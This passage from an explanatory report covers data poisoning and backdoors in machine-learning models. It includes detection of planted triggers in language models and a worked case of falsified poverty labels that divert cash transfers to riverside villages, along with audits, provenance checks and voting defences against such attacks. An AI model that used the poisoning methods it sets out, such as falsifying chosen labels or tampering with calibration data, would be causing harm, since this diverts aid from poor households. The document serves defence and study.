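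A measure of curvature finally helped. It uses second derivatives to estimate how much one token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a planted trigger would disconnect those weights more sharply than a jailbreak does. Scanning the vocabulary with this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The scan examines single tokens, so it would not directly find a trigger that depends on the subject of a conversation or on several words together.

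Detecting that something was wrong was much easier. The poisoned models scored up to 10 points higher or 7.5 points lower on a test of truthfulness than models fine-tuned on clean data, and they were easier to jailbreak. However, a buyer would not have the clean version for comparison. The researchers also attribute these side effects to their crude fine-tuning, which no attacker hoping to pass an ordinary audit would use.

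Examining a model's internal features has not solved the problem either. The Carnegie Mellon team trained networks to break the activations of two question-answering models into thousands of more readable features. One model was clean, and the other had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The models' features differed even on harmless text, so the team could not isolate a feature for the backdoor, although it knew the trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists as an open question whether such methods can reliably detect a password-triggered backdoor when the defender does not have the password.

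### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might try to disable any backdoor that a model could contain, without first establishing that there is one. TrojAI added tests of this in its last year and scored each repaired model by

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

A repair that halves the attack success rate and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The first factor is always 1 for clean models, so a program that changes nothing still has an average score above zero.

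On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored at least 0.94 by correcting the activations inside the model. SRI trained it on 288 networks, half of them with known backdoors, and on examples that carried the triggers. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on a published leaderboard scored 0.52, and NIST's example program scored 0.45.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filters that reject inputs suspected of carrying a trigger, and monitoring of the model in use. With the riverside model, a perfect filter would leave every village on a river without a score.

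## Auditing the cash-transfer model

The agency that runs the cash transfers can send interviewers back to the villages, which no software detector can do. In the worked example, someone has changed the scores of 80 of the 2,000 survey clusters to 10, when their true average is 45, and the model predicts 17 for every riverside place. A few dozen untampered measurements can reveal the change if the agency takes them in the right places.

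### Surveying a sample of villages again

The simplest audit picks clusters at random and repeats the interviews. If f of the N labels are false, the chance that a sample of n clusters contains none of them is

C(N − f, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − f/N)ⁿ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 80 false labels in 2,000, a sample of 50 misses all of them about 13% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 1.5%.

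A false label is easy to recognise once the agency has measured the village again. If household scores within a village have a standard deviation of 18, two genuine surveys of 25 households each would typically differ by about 5 points, in either direction. The false labels are always too low, by 35 points on average.

The agency can make the audit cheaper by concentrating on the lowest scores, because a false label attracts money for the attacker only by making a place look poor. As before, suppose that 280 clusters have recorded scores below 20 and 80 of these scores are false. The table gives the chance of missing every false label. The last two columns are for the variant that needs only 16 false labels and whose trigger is a river combined with a pale rectangle.

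| Clusters surveyed again | 80 false, sample from all clusters | 80 false, sample from lowest scores | 16 false, sample from all clusters | 16 false, sample from lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 3% | 92% | 46% |
| 50 | 13% | under 0.01% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 44% | under 0.01% |

Tan and colleagues put the cost of a national survey at US$1.5 million to US$2 million, which is $750 to $1,000 for each of 2,000 clusters. Repeating 100 clusters would cost up to $100,000, a quarter of the $400,000 that the attack diverts in one round of payments. Repeating 15 of the lowest-scoring clusters would cost about $15,000 and would miss the attack about 0.5% of the time. A small survey costs more per cluster, however, because the agency still has to train and equip a team. The agency should also sample some higher-scoring clusters, in case an attacker has made poor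 places look rich to deprive them of aid. The interviewers need the survey office's original coordinates, because the published ones can be off by 5 km.

The false labels may reveal the trigger by themselves. A random sample of 100 clusters contains four false labels on average, all beside rivers. Only 5% of clusters are riverside, so four unrelated errors would all fall beside rivers about once in 160,000 times. If an auditor compared the four clusters on 100 features, each present in 5% of clusters, the chance of finding one that all four shared by accident would be less than 0.1%. With only two false labels, that chance is about one in five.

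### Testing the model one feature at a time

An auditor who already suspects that the backdoor involves rivers can test the model without the training file. The agency measures ten riverside villages, which need not come from the original survey, and compares their measured scores with the model's predictions. True riverside scores have a standard deviation of 12, so the average of ten has a standard error of 12/√10, or about 3.8 points. The model's predictions are 28 points too low, which is more than seven standard errors.

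This test is powerful and cheap, but the auditor has to think of checking rivers. Aiken and colleagues checked their maps only for differences between urban and rural areas. An auditor who doesn't know which feature to suspect could test every feature on a map, such as coasts, mines, railways and border crossings, but at the usual 5% level, 100 tests of a sound model give five false alarms on average. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 100 features, that raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.5, or 13 points with ten villages per feature. The test would still easily detect the river's 28-point gap, but it would usually miss a 10-point bias.

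The number of clusters needed is a bigger problem than the threshold. A random sample of 200 clusters includes about ten with any given feature that occurs in 5% of places, so the same sample can be used to test many features. Pairs of features are much harder to test. One hundred features make 4,950 pairs, which raises the threshold only to about 17 points, but the river and the rectangle occur together in just 1% of clusters. A random sample would need 1,000 clusters to include ten with both, on average, and would cost half as much as a new survey.

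Once the auditor has found the affected group, a correction from Aiken and colleagues could help repair the payments. It gives each group a quota of aid that matches the share of its regions that are poor. Aiken and colleagues took those shares from their training data. In the poisoned data, at least 80% of the riverside clusters count as poor, so a quota based on that data would preserve the attack. A quota based on trusted measurements would bring riverside payments back to about the right total, but it would not show which riverside villages should get them. Aiken and colleagues' corrections also depended heavily on reliable records of which regions were urban, and this one would need an equally reliable map of rivers.

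### Who handled each label

The agency can find some false labels without fieldwork if it knows where each label came from. Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that employees and contractors can mislabel selected examples and hide them among accurate ones. Hershkovitz recommends provenance tracking, which means recording where data came from, who handled it and how they processed it. For a poverty label, the record would list the interviewer, the tablet, the date, the cleaning program and the person who merged the files.

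With such a record, the agency needs only some computing to recompute all 2,000 labels from the original answers and expose any score typed into the merged file. Cryptographic signatures protect the answers because, as with the hashes on image collections, any later edit breaks the match. But an interviewer who invents answers produces a valid signature for false data. Hershkovitz also notes that permanent records can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion.

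Provenance can also narrow the search for the culprit. Suppose 25 teams each surveyed 80 clusters, and a repeat survey finds four false labels. If the errors were unrelated, the chance that all four came from the same team would be 1 in 25³, or about 1 in 16,000. Finding all four in one team's work would therefore suggest a problem in the fieldwork, while finding them spread over many teams would suggest that someone changed the scores during cleaning or merging. The agency should first check how it assigned the teams, since one team may have surveyed most of the riverside villages.

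Test labels should come from a separate source, because a test that uses labels from the poisoned file misses about half of the riverside error. A different firm should collect the test labels, and nobody who handles the training data should be able to change them. A separate department in the same organisation may not be enough, because the conspirators in the fraud against GiveDirectly in the Democratic Republic of Congo had recruited members of the audit team.

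### Many models and a vote

An agency might prefer a model that a limited number of false labels cannot change. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into k separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot affect the other parts by reordering the file.

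Levine and Feizi's version for false labels lets every model study all the images but gives it only the labels in its own part. One false label can therefore change at most one model, moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up and closing the gap between them by two. The result cannot change as long as the number of false labels is no more than

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

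rounded down, and sometimes one less because of the rule for ties. With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote guarantees the result against at most 25 altered labels. The riverside attack uses 80.

Using more parts allows a stronger guarantee but leaves each model with fewer labels. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The guarantee is the largest number of changes to the training data at which at least half of the test images were certain to still be classified correctly. In the general version, the attacker can add or remove whole examples, and each model sees only the images in its own part.

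| Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy, false labels only | Guarantee, labels changed | Accuracy, general version | Guarantee, examples added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 25 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 90.3% | 124 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 | 44.5% | none |

The version for false labels loses little accuracy because the models learn most of what they need from unlabelled images. Satellite mapmakers could do the same, and Pettersson and colleagues already train part of their network on about 300,000 unlabelled locations. But the agency would need at least 160 parts and a unanimous vote to guarantee a result against 80 false labels. Each model would learn from 12 or 13 clusters, and many would have no riverside cluster.

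Wealth scores also need something other than a vote, since 50 models would rarely predict exactly the same number. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) takes the median of the models' predictions. To push the median across a cut-off, an attacker has to push enough individual predictions across it, whereas a single extreme value can move an average any distance. Suppose 51 models score a village and 40 of them put it above the cut-off of 25. The median stays above the cut-off as long as at least 26 do, so the attacker must change more than 14 models. At best, the paper could guarantee half of the predictions when an attacker altered 1% of the training data and 30% when the attacker altered 4%, the riverside rate, which is too few for a ministry that has to decide about every village.

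Even without a guarantee, the attack might fail. With 50 parts, each model trains on about two riverside clusters. Under the penalty of λ = 20 used earlier, two clusters lower a model's riverside prediction by only 28 × 2/22, or about 2.5 points, so the median stays near 42 and no new household qualifies. But the same calculation applies in the flooded country, where 80% of the riverside villages really are poor. The models would also predict about 42 there, and those villages would lose their payments. Khaddaj and colleagues point out this weakness in defences that rely on common features.

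Another obstacle is that methods of this kind can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than one model needs, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). A much better voting scheme may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that Levine and Feizi's method is within a constant factor of the best possible if the paper's conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

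### Paying, screening out or surveying

Officials can also change how they use the predictions. In August 2026 Pettersson and colleagues proposed a procedure called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), which combines a satellite model with ground surveys and limits the share of poor neighbourhoods that receive nothing. It works as follows:

1. Officials set a poverty line and choose e, the largest share of poor neighbourhoods they are willing to leave out.
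2. For every neighbourhood, the model gives a low estimate, which the true score should fall below only with probability e.
3. A calibration survey, kept out of training, provides n neighbourhoods that are truly at or below the line. For each one, officials subtract the line from the low estimate. A high result means that a poor neighbourhood looks well off.
4. They sort these results and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − e), rounded up, as the cut-off.
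5. They withhold aid from a new neighbourhood only if its own result is above the cut-off.
6. Among the rest, they pay a neighbourhood directly if a high estimate, corrected in a similar way, is below the line. They survey the others and pay those that prove to be poor.

With 99 poor neighbourhoods and e = 5%, the cut-off is the 95th result. If a new poor neighbourhood is like the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five and losing its aid. This is a form of conformal prediction, which requires the calibration neighbourhoods to be exchangeable with the new ones, meaning that only chance determines which group a neighbourhood is in.

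In the last step, SAFE tries many settings for the high estimate, from paying everyone who remains to surveying them all. It keeps the setting that gives the most aid per eligible recipient, as estimated from the calibration survey.

In a test with a poverty line of 20 and both kinds of error capped at 5%, the underlying method classified 69.3% of neighbourhoods without a visit, compared with 34% for standard conformal intervals. Pettersson and colleagues then simulated aid programmes in 17 countries, using models trained only on other countries and treating the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods as eligible. At every exclusion rate from 0 to 30%, SAFE gave more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using standard intervals.

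The assumed survey cost and budget favour SAFE over a full survey. Each visit costs 100, and visiting every neighbourhood would use the whole budget. At an exclusion rate of 5%, surveying the remaining neighbourhoods leaves about 21 for each eligible one, compared with 105 if officials pay them all without a survey and 421 if they already know which are poor. Cheaper surveys or a larger budget would narrow SAFE's lead.

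### When the calibration labels are false too

Pettersson and colleagues did not test SAFE on poisoned data. If only the training labels are false, the limit on exclusion still holds, because conformal prediction makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) point out in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. But the limit only protects poor neighbourhoods from being left out, so it does not prevent the riverside attack, which lets better-off neighbourhoods in.

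SAFE might still stop the attack, because 20 of the 100 riverside labels were not falsified. Suppose SAFE is set so that the true score should exceed the high estimate only 5% of the time. A model that learned the spread of the riverside labels correctly would put that estimate at about 53, well above the payment line, so the agency would survey the riverside villages and find that most are not poor. The attacker would have to falsify more than 95 of the labels to avoid the survey. But if surveys are expensive, SAFE could select a laxer setting automatically. If the allowed error rate is above 20%, the high estimate falls to about 10, and riverside villages receive money without a survey.

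A cap on wrongful payments might not prevent this. The attack adds 4,000 riverside recipients, only 4.4% of the 90,000 households above the line, so a 5% cap could allow all of them. The caps apply to the population as a whole, not to every group within it. Pettersson and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for important groups, but someone would again have to think of treating riverside households as a group.

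The limit on exclusion can fail if the calibration data come from the poisoned file. Of the 280 clusters recorded as poor, 80 are falsely recorded, and a model trained on the same file gives them low estimates, so SAFE never screens them out. All the exclusions it allows can then come from the 200 truly poor clusters, so a nominal limit of 5% can exclude 5% × 280/200, or 7%, of them.

The result is different if the model learned from other countries, as in the simulations, and only the local calibration survey is poisoned. The model then rates the riverside villages as moderately well off, while the survey records them as poor. SAFE counts them as poor places that the model missed, so it screens out fewer neighbourhoods, and the programme surveys or pays more of them. This still protects the poor but raises the programme's cost.

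Experiments on photographs confirm that changing a few chosen labels can make conformal prediction less reliable. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) found that random mistakes in calibration labels usually make the method more cautious, but adversarial ones can defeat it. With calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that changing two labels reduced how often the method's set of possible answers included the right one, from 89.7% to 85.9%. They raised this to 90.1% by choosing the most cautious cut-off consistent with two false labels, which made the answer sets slightly larger.

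Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect both training and calibration by dividing the data for each into parts and combining the results by vote. A poverty survey is too small for this, because a limit of 5% needs at least 19 poor neighbourhoods in each calibration part. If a fifth of the 2,000 clusters are set aside for calibration, about 56 of those have poor labels. That is enough for only two parts, so there is no majority when they disagree.

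A new calibration survey by a separate team would be more useful. Pettersson and colleagues already recommend a small, recent survey in each region because conditions change, and the same survey could be used to audit the old labels. The agency should also visit some of the places it pays directly, since SAFE surveys only the uncertain ones. If the attack succeeds in full, 40% of the 10,000 recipients are better-off riverside households, and a random sample of ten recipients would include at least one of them 99% of the time.

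### Telling an attack from bias or real poverty

Suppose the model predicts severe poverty beside rivers, and the agency has surveyed some riverside villages again. The agency can distinguish the main explanations by comparing the new survey scores with both the old labels and the model's predictions.

| Old labels | Predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match the new survey | Match the new survey | The villages really are poor |
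| Match the new survey | Too low | Ordinary bias in the model |
| Too low | Too low | An attack, careless data collection or a recovery since the old survey |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a village that was poor after a flood may have since recovered, and because careless data are common. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, though not necessarily because of malice. Careless errors should make some scores too high and others too low, and should be scattered across the map, whereas 80 identical scores of 10 beside rivers suggest a deliberate change. Investigators would still need evidence about people, such as access logs or a contractor's messages, to establish intent.

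While it investigates, the agency may be tempted to suspend payments beside rivers. Let p be the probability of an attack. If the agency does nothing and there is an attack, 4,000 poorer households elsewhere go unpaid. If it suspends the payments, it wrongly cuts off about 500 poor riverside households in the attacked country and 4,000 in the flooded one. Suspension harms fewer households on average only if

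500p + 4,000(1 − p) < 4,000p

which means that p must be above 53%. Ten visits to riverside villages would usually settle the question and would cost about as much as 100 payments.

Deleting suspicious records carries the same risk. Hershkovitz calls retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy. The agency could resurvey all 100 riverside clusters for up to $100,000, replace the old scores and retrain the model. Resurveying would keep the truly poor riverside villages in the data, so the model could still learn what distinguishes them from their neighbours.

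A similar repair would help if the cause were ordinary bias. The old labels would then be correct, but more measurements beside rivers would help the model separate the river from whatever it had confused with poverty. The agency therefore doesn't need to prove intent before correcting the payments. If it finds evidence of an attack, it should also check the other labels that the same people handled, because the attacker may have planted more than one rule.
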